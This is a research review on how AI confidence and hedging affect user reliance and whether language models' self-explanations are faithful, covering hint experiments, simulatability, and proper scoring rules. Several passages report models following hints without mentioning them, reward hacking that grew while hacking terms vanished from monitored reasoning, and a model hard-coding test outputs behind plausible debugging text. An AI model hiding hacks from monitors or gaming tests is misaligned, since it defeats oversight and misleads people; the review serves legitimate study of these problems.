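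Within the group that saw impersonal hedges, however, people agreed with 70.9% of the hedged answers and 84.7% of the others, a difference of almost 14 points. For first-person hedges, the difference was only 6 points and not significant. First-person hedges seem to have made people warier of the whole system. When the AI was wrong but did not hedge, people in this group answered correctly 43.6% of the time, compared with about 33% in the other two AI groups. They were also less willing to use the system in future.

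Kim and colleagues added hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether the answer was right. The hedges improved accuracy because the AI was wrong so often that it helped people to doubt any of its answers. With a more reliable AI, random hedges could reduce accuracy, because when the AI was right, impersonal hedges lowered the share of people who answered correctly from 94.8% to 83.1%.

Small changes in wording can have a large effect on how often people rely on an AI's answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". They also relied on 68% of answers that began "I would answer it's", with no mention of certainty.

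These effects are useful only if the wording matches the AI's accuracy. To estimate the effect of such a match, Steyvers and colleagues took their experiment, in which people read answers worded with low, medium or high confidence, and reanalyzed only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, readers' estimates of whether the AI was right were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, probably because they knew too little to find a better answer when they doubted the AI's.

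Asking a model to sound unsure can also distort its reasons. In one physics question, two carts collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity after the collision. When Steyvers and colleagues told it to express doubt, it suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

### A certainty score next to the explanation

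A system can also state its confidence as a number and explain where the uncertainty comes from. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Show me the evidence* with 208 people who checked factual claims with an AI's help. Everyone saw the AI's verdict and a certainty score, and could open the two documents the verdict was based on. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the third got only a sentence restating the verdict and the score.

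One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI judged this false with 31% certainty, but the explanation of the verdict sounded much firmer, stating that one quotation "directly contradicts the claim". The explanation of the uncertainty listed passages that raised or lowered the AI's certainty. Some participants found such explanations contradictory or confusing.

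For each claim, people chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. They used the verdict 62.6% of the time when the AI's certainty was above 50% and 46.5% when it was below. They were also slightly more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high. The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the verdict or how confident they were. Their average confidence was 5.78 out of 7 with explanations of uncertainty, 5.70 with explanations of the verdict and 5.78 with neither.

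Because all three groups had already seen the score, this result suggests that reasons for the uncertainty added little to it, not that explaining uncertainty is useless. The effect of the score itself is also unclear, because Warren and colleagues used the AI's real certainty for eight claims and never showed the same claim with a different score. The low-certainty claims may have had weaker evidence.

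Participants did well at spotting errors. They used 73.4% of the correct verdicts but only 35.7% of the incorrect ones, a much larger difference than in the exam-problem and Theta experiments. Easy access to evidence is a likely reason, since 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim.

### What happens when readers learn of errors

In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) report two experiments in which people judged witnesses. A confident witness normally seems more credible than a hesitant one. But an error hurt a witness's credibility more when the witness had been confident about it, and afterward the less confident witness could seem more credible. Tenney and colleagues conclude that people consider whether a witness's confidence matches their accuracy. If readers judged AI the same way, an AI that always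 sounded certain would lose their trust as they discovered its mistakes.

That requires readers to learn about the mistakes. In court, an opposing lawyer has a reason to expose them. A person using an AI often asks because they don't know the answer, and nobody else is checking it. The experiments on hedging didn't point out mistakes to readers either. Kim and colleagues waited until participants had finished to remind them that some of the medical answers might have been wrong, so participants had little chance to discover that the hedges were random.

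Many readers don't check answers even when they can. In the experiment with Theta, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they clicked and 24.2% if they didn't. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, but the sources probably helped too.

An explanation can make checking seem unnecessary. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, an explanation reduced the share of people who said they would ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%. In the fact-checking study, 83% of people without a real explanation opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that had one. So an explanation that makes an answer more convincing may also make readers less likely to discover that the answer is wrong.

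Learning that an answer was wrong doesn't show whether its explanation was faithful. In think-aloud sessions before the Theta experiment, nine of 16 participants thought ChatGPT's explanations were at least somewhat faithful to how it had reached its answers. Kim and colleagues point out that users cannot check this without access to the model's internals. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw only unfaithful explanations rated the responses as trustworthy as people who saw only genuine ones did.

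## Language models explaining themselves: does confidence track faithfulness?

Researchers can test a self-explanation by planting a cause for the model's answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. Such experiments show that a fluent explanation can omit the cause that changed the answer. Studies from 2026 have produced conflicting results on whether the model's confidence helps identify these omissions.

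### Hints that change the answer

A typical hint experiment has four steps:

1. Ask a model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor guessed a particular answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the hint changed the answer.
4. Check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) used hidden cues of this kind. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) did the same with reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, and reported much the same result.

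Newer models still sometimes fail to mention hints that influenced their answers, some far more often than others. Across 12 models in *Lie to Me* (2026), the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 answers that a hint had influenced. The rate was 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash. In a smaller comparison on difficult science questions, *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) found rates of 89.4% for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B.

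These percentages depend partly on the method used to judge whether a model acknowledged a hint. The figures in *Lie to Me* come from a Claude Sonnet model acting as judge. A second, two-stage method raised the rate for GPT-OSS-120B from 84.9% to 94.7% and lowered the rate for OLMo-3.1-32B-Think from 81.0% to 71.9%.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection to hint experiments in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. These experiments can test an explanation only when the model follows the hint, and better models do so less often. A model that ignored every hint would leave no cases to examine, even though its explanations of ordinary answers could still be unfaithful.

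### Predicting the model's next answer

Mayne and colleagues start instead from the idea that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. Suppose a model decides that a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, sees the patient's details and the first model's answer, but not the explanation. It then reads about another patient, who differs in one or two features, and predicts what the first model will answer. Finally, it makes the same prediction with the explanation in view. The simulatability gain is the difference in accuracy:

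$$\text{gain} = \text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}$$

When predictions are already accurate, an explanation has little room to improve them. A normalized version therefore divides the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10 points and the normalized gain is one third. A negative value means the explanations made predictions worse.

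The study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas, and averaged the results over five predictors. The second case in each pair normally came from the same dataset as the first, so it was realistic, unlike much randomly edited text. Explanations from every model helped, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points and normalized gains of 11% to 37%.

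In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave their job. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's cited low pay, an entry-level position, age and education. The two models gave different answers about a similar employee who had more education and had been at the company longer. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's answer about this second employee when given that model's own explanation, but all five were wrong when given the other model's.

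When Mayne and colleagues replaced models' explanations with ones written by models from other families that had given the same answer, the normalized gain in prediction fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points, from between 30% and 36%. They take the drop, which was statistically clear for all five families, as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks. But roughly nine tenths of the gain remained, so much of it comes from what any capable model would say in defense of the answer. The gain shows that the explanation is useful for prediction, which is weaker than showing that it describes the computation.

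Some explanations were very poor guides to the model's behavior. In a moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a vehicle continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing the principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. The principle sounds firm and general, but the model did not follow it when doing so would have killed the women.

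Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors predict the next answer incorrectly after reading it. This happened in 7.7% of cases for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15.1% for the small Qwen3-0.6B. The definition does not require the predictors to have been right beforehand, so some of these explanations may have failed to correct a mistake rather than caused one.

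### Stated confidence and simulatability gain

The models also rated their confidence as high, medium or low. The table pools the results for all 18.

| Stated confidence | Correct predictions without the explanation | Correct predictions with it | Gain (points) | Model's own answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 67.4% | 79.4% | 11.9 | 57.3% |
| Medium | 68.6% | 78.8% | 10.2 | 58.1% |
| Low | 59.4% | 63.9% | 4.5 | 67.8% |

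The models were right most often when they reported low confidence. But their high-confidence explanations were more helpful for predicting what the model would do. The high-confidence cases weren't simply easier to predict, since without the explanations, predictors did slightly worse on them than on the medium-confidence ones.

For all eight proprietary models, the gain was larger at high confidence than at medium, by between 2.4 points (GPT-5.2) and 8.6 points (Gemini 3 Pro). Among the ten open models, it was larger at high confidence for five and smaller for the other five. Model size does not fully explain this split. Gemma 3 4B gained 18.5 points at high confidence and 11.6 at medium, while the much larger Qwen3-32B gained 13.5 and 13.8.

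The result for low confidence deserves little weight. Models chose that rating for only about 2% of the predictions, and some open models showed their largest gain at that rating. The low pooled figure may mostly reflect which models reported low confidence.

A difference between datasets could also produce the pattern. The average normalized gain was 42.8% on the diabetes data but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. If a model reported high confidence more often on the diabetes data than on the moral dilemmas, confidence would correlate with larger gains even if it were uninformative within each dataset. The published breakdown is by model, not by dataset, so this remains possible. Mayne and colleagues call these experiments initial, which seems right.

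### Uncertain answers and unsupported steps

In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) ask whether a model's answer depends on the steps that its written reasoning presents as support. Suppose a model tries one approach to an equation, abandons it, tries another and writes "x = 7", then answers 7. The last step is enough to justify the answer. If the abandoned attempt still affects how likely the model is to answer 7, the answer depends on something the reasoning does not present as a reason.

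To measure this, a capable language model first identifies which earlier steps are enough to derive each later step and the answer. Liu and colleagues then compare the model's probabilities for the answer when it has all of the reasoning, only the supporting steps, or none of the steps. The unfaithfulness of the answer is

$$U = \frac{D_1}{D_1 + D_2}$$

where D₁ is the influence of the other steps once the supporting ones are known, and D₂ is the influence of the supporting steps. A score of 0 means that the answer depends only on the steps that support it.

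They checked the measure by telling a model that an expert had endorsed its earlier answer and instructing it to use this information without mentioning it. The answer's unfaithfulness rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on a set of mathematics problems and from 2.9% to 6.2% on harder problems.

When a model was more confident in its answer, the answer was more likely to depend on the reasoning steps the model gave for it. The rank correlation between unfaithfulness and uncertainty, measured as the entropy of the model's probabilities for each token, was positive for every model and dataset, ranging from 0.33 to 0.80.

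For the reasoning as a whole, unfaithfulness had no clear link to the model's confidence in its answer. With the largest model, its correlations with the entropy of the answer were only 0.04, 0.15 and 0.09 on the three datasets. For individual steps, the link between a step's unfaithfulness and its own entropy weakened with distance from the answer and sometimes reversed. A confident answer is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning as a whole is faithful. On the mathematics problems, the largest model's unfaithfulness averaged 17.7% overall but 3.1% at the answer, so most of the mismatch was in the part of the reasoning where the answer's certainty was uninformative.

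Neither kind of unfaithfulness was consistently related to whether the answer was correct.

### How certainty can distort the measure

Part of the correlation between entropy and unfaithfulness at the answer may come from how unfaithfulness is measured. If the supporting steps end with "x = 7", they usually make the answer nearly certain, so the other steps can barely change it, and both entropy and unfaithfulness are close to zero. The two would correlate even if problems differed only in whether the final step merely repeated a result.

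Jia and colleagues found a more direct problem with certainty in a measure of their own. They reason that if the written reasoning contains everything that determined the answer, hiding the prompt should make no difference once the model has the reasoning. They therefore compare the model's probabilities for the answer A with both the prompt P and the reasoning C available, and with the prompt hidden:

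$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P, C)\,\|\,p(A \mid C)\big)$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. A large value should mean that the model took a shortcut from the prompt to the answer, such as by copying a hint.

The problem arises when the model is nearly certain. Suppose it gives its answer a probability of 0.999 with the prompt visible. If that probability falls to 0.01 when the prompt is hidden and only the reasoning remains, the divergence is about 4.6. If it falls to 0.0001, the divergence is about 9.2. The second score is twice as bad, even though the reasoning alone would almost never have produced the answer in either case.

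In a model that Jia and colleagues trained to repair computer code, the divergence depended strongly on the entropy of the answer, but not in a consistent direction. A gradient-based measure, which estimates how sensitive the answer is to each part of the text, varied much more smoothly. Jia and colleagues therefore rely mainly on gradients when answers are nearly certain. Liu and colleagues also build their scores from divergences, so the same instability could affect their results for the most confident answers.

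A related measure, which hides the reasoning instead of the prompt, ranked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B as more faithful than Qwen3-8B, the reverse of the order in the hint experiment. The entropy and gradient measures got the order right, but with only two models to rank, a random ranking would be right half the time.

Another of Jia and colleagues' measures is designed to reward certainty. It gives reasoning a better score if a separate model, after reading it, has low entropy about the answer. The one-sided explanations in Palod and colleagues' exam experiment would probably score well, even though a different model wrote them. Jia and colleagues say that a good score shows only that the reasoning contains enough information to determine the answer, not that the model used it. They treat the measure as one of three requirements. Using it alone would reward persuasive reasoning.

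### Probabilities returned with a decision

The evidence against relying on confidence comes from a different kind of system, the typed decision model, which takes a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. Software can act on these probabilities directly. A company might use such a model to choose which department should handle a message. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) audits two of these systems, Laya and Jev. Neither explains itself in words, so the audit tests rankings of the input words instead of self-explanations.

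For Laya, Brom removed each word in turn and ranked the words by how much their removal lowered the probability of the chosen option. Brom then tested each ranking with a deletion score like the one for saliency maps, deleting words instead of parts of an image.

Two requests in Portuguese show why the probability was a poor guide to how informative the ranking was. One asked for the time difference between California and New York, and the model chose the matching option with a probability of 0.997. The ranking was informative here, since the word "horária", which makes the request a question about time, accounted for almost all of that probability. The other asked for notifications about calendar events, and the model's choice had a higher probability, 0.9999. The ranking was nearly worthless for this request because deleting any single word made no difference to the choice.

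Across 1,000 requests in each of two languages, the correlation between probability and faithfulness changed sign between versions of Laya. In Portuguese, more confident decisions tended to have more faithful rankings before fine-tuning (a correlation of 0.38) and less faithful ones after fine-tuning on Portuguese examples (−0.25). The English correlations were weaker and also changed sign.

Fine-tuning may have changed the relation between confidence and faithfulness because the model relied less on the words in the request. When Brom deleted the whole request, the fine-tuned model still made the same choice 42% of the time, compared with 21% to 23% without fine-tuning and 20% expected by chance. It had apparently learned which options were common. A ranking of the request's words can't explain a confident decision well if that decision depends on the list of options.

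A stricter test gave a more consistent but very small effect. Brom ranked the words by exact Shapley values and compared each ranking with every other possible order for the same request. In all four tests of Laya, confident decisions had more faithful rankings. But raising a decision's probability from 50% to 99.995% would move its ranking up by only 4 to 10 percentiles, and the average was already around the 94th percentile. For Jev, the direction was clear in only one of four tests. Brom concludes that people cannot use the probability to choose which explanations to trust, and must test each explanation they need to be faithful.

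### Three kinds of certainty

The results are almost mirror images. In the audit, a decision's probability separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.96, but was a poor guide to the explanation. In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, confidence gave some information about the explanation but none of any use about the answer. One reason is that the studies measured different things:

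| What counts as certainty | What explains the answer | Test of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The word "high", "medium" or "low", chosen by the model | An explanation in ordinary language | Whether it helps predict answers to similar cases |
| The entropy of the model's probabilities for the answer | Written reasoning steps | Whether the answer depends on the steps that support it |
| The probability a system returns for its chosen option | A ranking of the input words | How fast the probability falls as top-ranked words disappear |

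A model generates the word "high" the same way it generates any other word, so the word need not match the model's internal probabilities. Answer entropy is computed from those probabilities, but a reasoning model has usually written out its conclusion before it answers. Low entropy may then mean only that the model has little uncertainty about which conclusion it wrote. The developers of Laya and Jev describe calibration as a training goal, which helps explain why the two systems' probabilities track correctness. But it gives no reason to expect those probabilities to track the quality of a word ranking that someone else computes afterward.

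The studies also conflict less than their titles suggest. Mayne and colleagues report averages over hundreds of thousands of predictions, enough to detect small differences. In their pooled results, moving from medium to high confidence meant fewer than two more correct predictions per hundred. Even for Gemini 3 Pro, the difference was fewer than nine. An average difference like this can be real but of little use in judging a single explanation, which is the case that concerns Brom. Developers might use stated confidence to decide which groups of explanations to check first, but a user should not treat a model's confidence as a reason to accept its explanation.

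Each of these studies relates only one kind of certainty to faithfulness, so they don't show how much of their disagreement comes from the type of certainty and how much from the faithfulness test. A better comparison would measure all three kinds for the same answers and relate each to the faithfulness of the same explanations.

### Training that changes what the reasoning mentions

Training can also make written reasoning look better without making it more faithful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Google's researchers used a small training run, which was not part of any released model, to estimate the effect of applying training pressure directly to a model's written reasoning. The model sometimes used reward hacks, which are ways of getting a good grade without doing the task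 properly.

During training, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Someone who monitored the model by looking for such terms would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the run began with 1,000 hacks, and the number grew in line with the signs of hacking. At first, the model would have mentioned 888 hacks and taken 112 without mentioning them. By the end, there would have been 1,260 hacks, of which the model mentioned about 801 and left 459 unmentioned. Unmentioned hacks would have quadrupled, while mentioned hacks would have fallen by only a tenth. Most of the drop in hacking terms would then have come from reasoning that still mentioned the hack but used fewer of the words a monitor might look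 for.

In a comparable run with the reasoning no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the fall in mentions. Readers often prefer explanations that sound firm or tidy, and rewarding those qualities might have a similar effect, though this run did not test that.

Reasoning can also become less open when the reward depends only on the solution. Jia and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to repair faulty programs and rewarded it for passing visible tests. The model learned to write programs that listed the expected output for each of these tests. It passed nearly all of them but only about 32% of the hidden tests. The model almost never mentioned this in its reasoning. In one case it recommended comparing parts of a grid with a sliding window and adding error handling, which sounds like competent debugging,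 but the program it wrote contained the memorized answers.

They then changed the training so that only the reasoning text, and not the prompt or the final answer, contributed directly to weight updates. The model still cheated, but its reasoning now usually showed this. The change also helped when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary mathematics problems and later gave it wrong hints, which it had never seen in training. It followed the hints about as often as a model trained in the usual way. The usually trained model's reasoning mentioned the hints less and less as training went on, but with the modified training, the reasoning at least implicitly referred to the hint in about 90% of the answers that followed one.

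## Scoring rules that penalize unwarranted certainty

Developers who reward explanations for sounding firm may get firmer explanations without getting more faithful ones. Weather forecasters faced a similar problem. Brier (1950) observed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that a forecaster can find it easier to analyze the scoring system than the weather, and may then forecast something other than what they expect. In one series of 85 forecasts that Brier tabulated, rain followed only half of the forecasts that gave it a probability of at least 80%. Brier proposed a score that forecasters cannot expect to improve by exaggerating.

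The mathematics of these scoring rules is well established, but they are harder to apply to explanations, because an explanation must first yield a prediction that can turn out right or wrong.

### Why some scores reward overstatement

Suppose exactly one of three features, A, B or C, decided a model's answer. A researcher thinks it was A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.2. The researcher divides a total weight of 1 among the features and then learns which one decided the answer.

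The simplest score is the weight on the true feature. If the researcher reports the three probabilities honestly, the expected score is

$$0.5 \cdot 0.5 + 0.3 \cdot 0.3 + 0.2 \cdot 0.2 = 0.38$$

Putting all the weight on A gives a score of 1 in half of cases and 0 in the rest, for an expected score of 0.50. The researcher therefore scores better by claiming a certainty they don't have. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call this rule the linear score in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* and note that it encourages forecasters to overstate the probability of whatever they consider most likely.

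The quadratic score corrects this by subtracting the sum of the squared weights. If the report is p and the true feature is i, the score is

$$S(p, i) = 2p_i - \sum_{j} p_j^2$$

The honest report now earns 2 × 0.38 − 0.38 = 0.38 on average, while all the weight on A earns 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0. For any beliefs q and any report p, the expected score is

$$\sum_j q_j^2 - \sum_j (p_j - q_j)^2$$

The report affects only the second sum, which is 0 if the researcher reports their beliefs honestly and grows as the report moves away from them. The rule therefore penalizes excessive caution as much as exaggeration of the same size.

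Brier's score is the squared distance between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better, but it ranks reports in the same order. In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time scores 0.42. Forecasting dry weather with certainty every time scores 0.60, even though it is right on seven of the ten occasions.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't raise their expected score by reporting something other than their true beliefs. It is strictly proper if reporting anything else lowers their expected score. The quadratic score is strictly proper, but the linear score is not proper.

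Gneiting and Raftery prove a result that covers every well-behaved scoring rule. For a yes-or-no event, the result can be shown as a curve that plots an honest forecaster's expected score against the probability they believe. A rule is strictly proper if this curve bends upward throughout and each possible report corresponds to a straight line that touches the curve at the reported probability. Someone who believes 60% but reports 95% has an expected score equal to the height of the 95% line at 60%, which is below the honest score on the curve. Any curve that bends upward throughout produces a strictly proper rule, so there are infinitely many such rules.

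The logarithmic score, ln pᵢ, is another common scoring rule. In the three-feature example, the honest report has an expected score of −1.03. Putting all the weight on A lowers the expected score to minus infinity, because there is a 50% chance that the true feature is one the researcher gave no weight.

An honest forecaster's expected logarithmic score is minus the entropy of their beliefs. Low entropy therefore improves the score, but only when the forecaster has good reason to be certain. A researcher who establishes that A was decisive and puts all the weight on it also earns the maximum quadratic score, 1. Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal as making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

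The choice between the two rules is partly practical. A single confident mistake can ruin a forecaster's average under the logarithmic score, while the quadratic score always stays between −1 and 1. But while building a forecasting app, Greenberg (2018, *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*) found that the quadratic score can confuse people. On a true-or-false question, it gives positive points to anyone who put more than about 29% on the correct answer, even if they thought it was probably wrong.

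Accuracy has a different weakness, which is that overstating confidence neither raises nor lowers it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a hypothetical spam filter that flags 500 emails with a stated probability of 95%, although only 400 of them are spam. Its accuracy on these emails is 80%, and would still be 80% if it stated the correct probability.

### What a bonus for concentration does

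A benchmark designer might use the quadratic score for honesty and add a bonus for concentration, as benchmarks do when they combine a faithfulness score with an entropy or Gini score. Suppose the bonus is half the sum of the squared weights. The total is then

$$2p_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j p_j^2$$

and the best report for the researcher is no longer 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07. The table gives the expected scores of four reports under each rule.

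| Report on A, B and C | Linear | Quadratic | Logarithmic | Quadratic with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.38 | −1.03 | 0.57 |
| Exaggerated: 0.67, 0.27, 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.33 | −1.14 | 0.59 |
| All weight on A | 0.50 | 0 | −∞ | 0.50 |
| Equal weights | 0.33 | 0.33 | −1.10 | 0.50 |

The same calculation works for a bonus of any size. If the bonus is λ times the sum of the squared weights, with λ below 1, the best report for d features is

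$$p_j = \frac{1}{d} + \frac{q_j - \frac{1}{d}}{1 - \lambda}$$

as long as no weight falls below 0. Each belief moves away from an equal share by a factor of 1/(1 − λ), so even a small bonus makes some exaggeration pay. In the three-feature example, C disappears from the best report once λ reaches 0.6, and at 0.8 the best report puts all the weight on A.

Gneiting and Raftery give a precedent in the predictive model choice criterion, which statisticians have used to compare models. It adds the squared error of a forecast's average to the forecast's variance, and lower totals are better. Forecasters can therefore improve their expected total by reporting a single number and hiding all their uncertainty.

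A general penalty on certainty would be no better. If λ is −1, the best report is 0.42, 0.32 and 0.27, which understates what the researcher knows. A strictly proper rule already penalizes unwarranted certainty by the right amount. Adding a reward or penalty for looking certain lets researchers improve their expected score by misreporting their beliefs.

### Why attribution weights are usually not probabilities

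These results do not apply directly to saliency maps. In the three-feature example, one feature was decisive, and the weights gave the probability that each feature was the decisive one. An attribution of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 normally means that all four features contributed, in those proportions. No single feature turns out to be the true one, so there is no outcome against which to compute the quadratic score.

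One way around this is to have the explanation predict the results of interventions:

1. Record the explanation.
2. Have someone else choose the changes to test, such as deleting a particular word.
3. State the probability f, based on the explanation, that each change will flip the model's answer.
4. Make the changes, run the model, and score each forecast by the squared difference between f and the result, which is 1 if the answer flipped and 0 if it didn't.

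This is the Brier score for a single yes-or-no event, in the form that *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses. If the answer flips a fraction q of the time, the expected loss is

$$q(1-q) + (f-q)^2$$

If deleting a word flips the answer 60% of the time, a forecast of 95% has an expected loss of 0.36, compared with 0.24 for a forecast of 60%. (Brier's own formula counts both outcomes, which doubles these figures.) Anyone who knows only the 60% rate can't get the expected loss below 0.24, but the additional 0.12 comes from overstating the probability.

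If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, deleting a word from one sentence either flips the answer or doesn't. A 60% chance of flipping would then describe a group of cases, such as all requests containing that word. A forecaster can still state a probability for a single case, but researchers need many cases to check whether such probabilities match how often the answer flips.

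An existing measure comes close to this. Yeh and colleagues proposed explanation infidelity in 2019, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write it as

$$\mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\right)^2\right]$$

where φ is the attribution, I is a change to the input x, and s is the model's score. The attribution predicts how much the score will fall, and the measure squares the error. With squared error, the best prediction is the average fall, so exaggerating it makes the expected result worse.

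In the four-feature example, removing one feature at a time gives an infidelity of 0 for the true contributions, 0.007 for the squared weights, 0.013 for equal weights, 0.05 for the reversed map and 0.125 for the map with all its weight on the top feature. That last map has the worst infidelity, although its correlation score of 0.77 was far better than the reversed map's −1.

Infidelity makes sense only if the attribution is in the same units as the model's output, and many attributions are not. In DocXEval, infidelity disagreed with the other faithfulness metrics. The disagreement is partly expected because deletion scores ignore the sizes of the weights, but this does not prove that infidelity was right.

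### Probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions

Language models can state such predictions in words. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), a model predicts whether its answer would change without a particular cue in the prompt, and what the new answer would be. The researchers then check both predictions against the model's behavior. But a yes-or-no prediction leaves out the model's confidence. A model that assigns a 60% chance to a change and one that assigns 95% would both predict a change and get the same score.

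Asking for a probability discourages unwarranted certainty only if the score depends on the probability's value. Ranking measures such as AUC depend only on the order of the forecasts, so inflating every forecast without changing that order leaves them the same. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) studied AI agents that repeatedly estimate their chance of completing a task in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*. They built a strictly proper score for the whole series of estimates by adding up a strictly proper score at each step. In their experiments, correcting the agents' probabilities could change this score substantially while leaving ranking measures almost unchanged.

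A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without knowing which words matter. If deleting a word flips the answer 60% of the time on average, forecasting 60% for every word is enough to be calibrated. A strictly proper scoring rule gives a better score to someone who correctly separates the words that almost always matter from those that rarely do.

### Who turns the explanation into a forecast?

An explanation method could supply the probabilities itself, which would avoid reader error. But the score would then test only those probabilities, so a language model could attach an accurate 60% to an invented story about its reasoning without being penalized for the story.

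If a reader makes the forecast from the explanation, the score depends on both the text and how the reader interprets it. For example, one reader might take the claim that an answer "often" depends on a certain word to mean 60% of the time, and another might take it to mean 95%. If the true rate is 60%, their expected losses are 0.24 and 0.36. A knowledgeable reader might also predict the model's behavior well even if the explanation is useless.

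Comparing forecasts made with and without the explanation helps separate these effects. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) does this with both people and language models as readers. The human participants had to predict the answer a "robot" would give, not the one they thought was correct. Averaging over several readers, as Mayne and colleagues did, makes the result depend less on the habits of any one reader.

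*Predictive Credit* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents that propose scientific experiments. It measures how much an agent's explanation improves forecasts of the experiment's outcome, compared with explanations from other cases. It also tests "prediction cards", which divide an explanation into explicit fields that researchers can check. The cards reduced drift between repeated forecasts in two tests, though this was a secondary outcome. Similar cards might also reduce errors in interpreting explanations of a model's own answers, but this is an inference.

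The comparison should take the difference between the reader's losses with and without the explanation on the same set of interventions. The forecast a reader makes with the explanation cannot affect the loss without it, so the difference is still a proper score. Dividing the difference by the largest possible improvement, as the normalized simulatability gain does, is less safe. Meteorologists' "skill scores" have the same form, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that they are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier score, Murphy showed in 1973 that the advantage of misreporting becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows, so the problem mainly affects small tests.

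When these studies tested explanations of a model's own answers, they measured how often predictions were correct but did not score the stated probabilities. Scoring them with a proper scoring rule is a natural next step, but none of these studies shows that it would produce more faithful explanations.

### Does an explanation beat random words?

An explanation can also look decisive while identifying nothing useful. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, test for this by comparing the words an explanation ranks highest with randomly chosen words. They keep the top 20% of words, remove or replace the rest, and calculate how much of the model's original score survives:

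$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(\text{kept words}) - s(\text{empty text})}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{empty text})}$$

In the paper's example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 78% probability of being positive. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the probability is 72%, and with no text it is 50%. The retention is therefore (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. The calculation is repeated for 50 random two-word sets, and if the explanation beats 46 of them, its win rate is 92%.

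They applied this to seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using attention-based and gradient-based attributions. When they deleted the other words, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, English dataset and method had a win rate below 50%. Basu and Chakraborty call these "anti-faithful", which is too strong for most of them. Nine had win rates between 45% and 50%, and only two were below 40%. Ties also count against the explanation, so even a random one would average slightly below 50%. The more cautious conclusion, that many of these attributions were no better than random, is still a serious criticism.

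The win rate also depends on whether Basu and Chakraborty deleted the other words or replaced them with text from other examples. For Llama 3.2 on a dataset of logical relations between sentences, the attention map's win rate was 86.4% with deletion but 42.6% with replacement. On long film reviews, it rose from 71.3% with deletion to 91.8% with replacement. Such large gaps were unusual. For attention maps on the three datasets of shorter texts, the median gap was 1.7 points. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating the gap as a measure of uncertainty.

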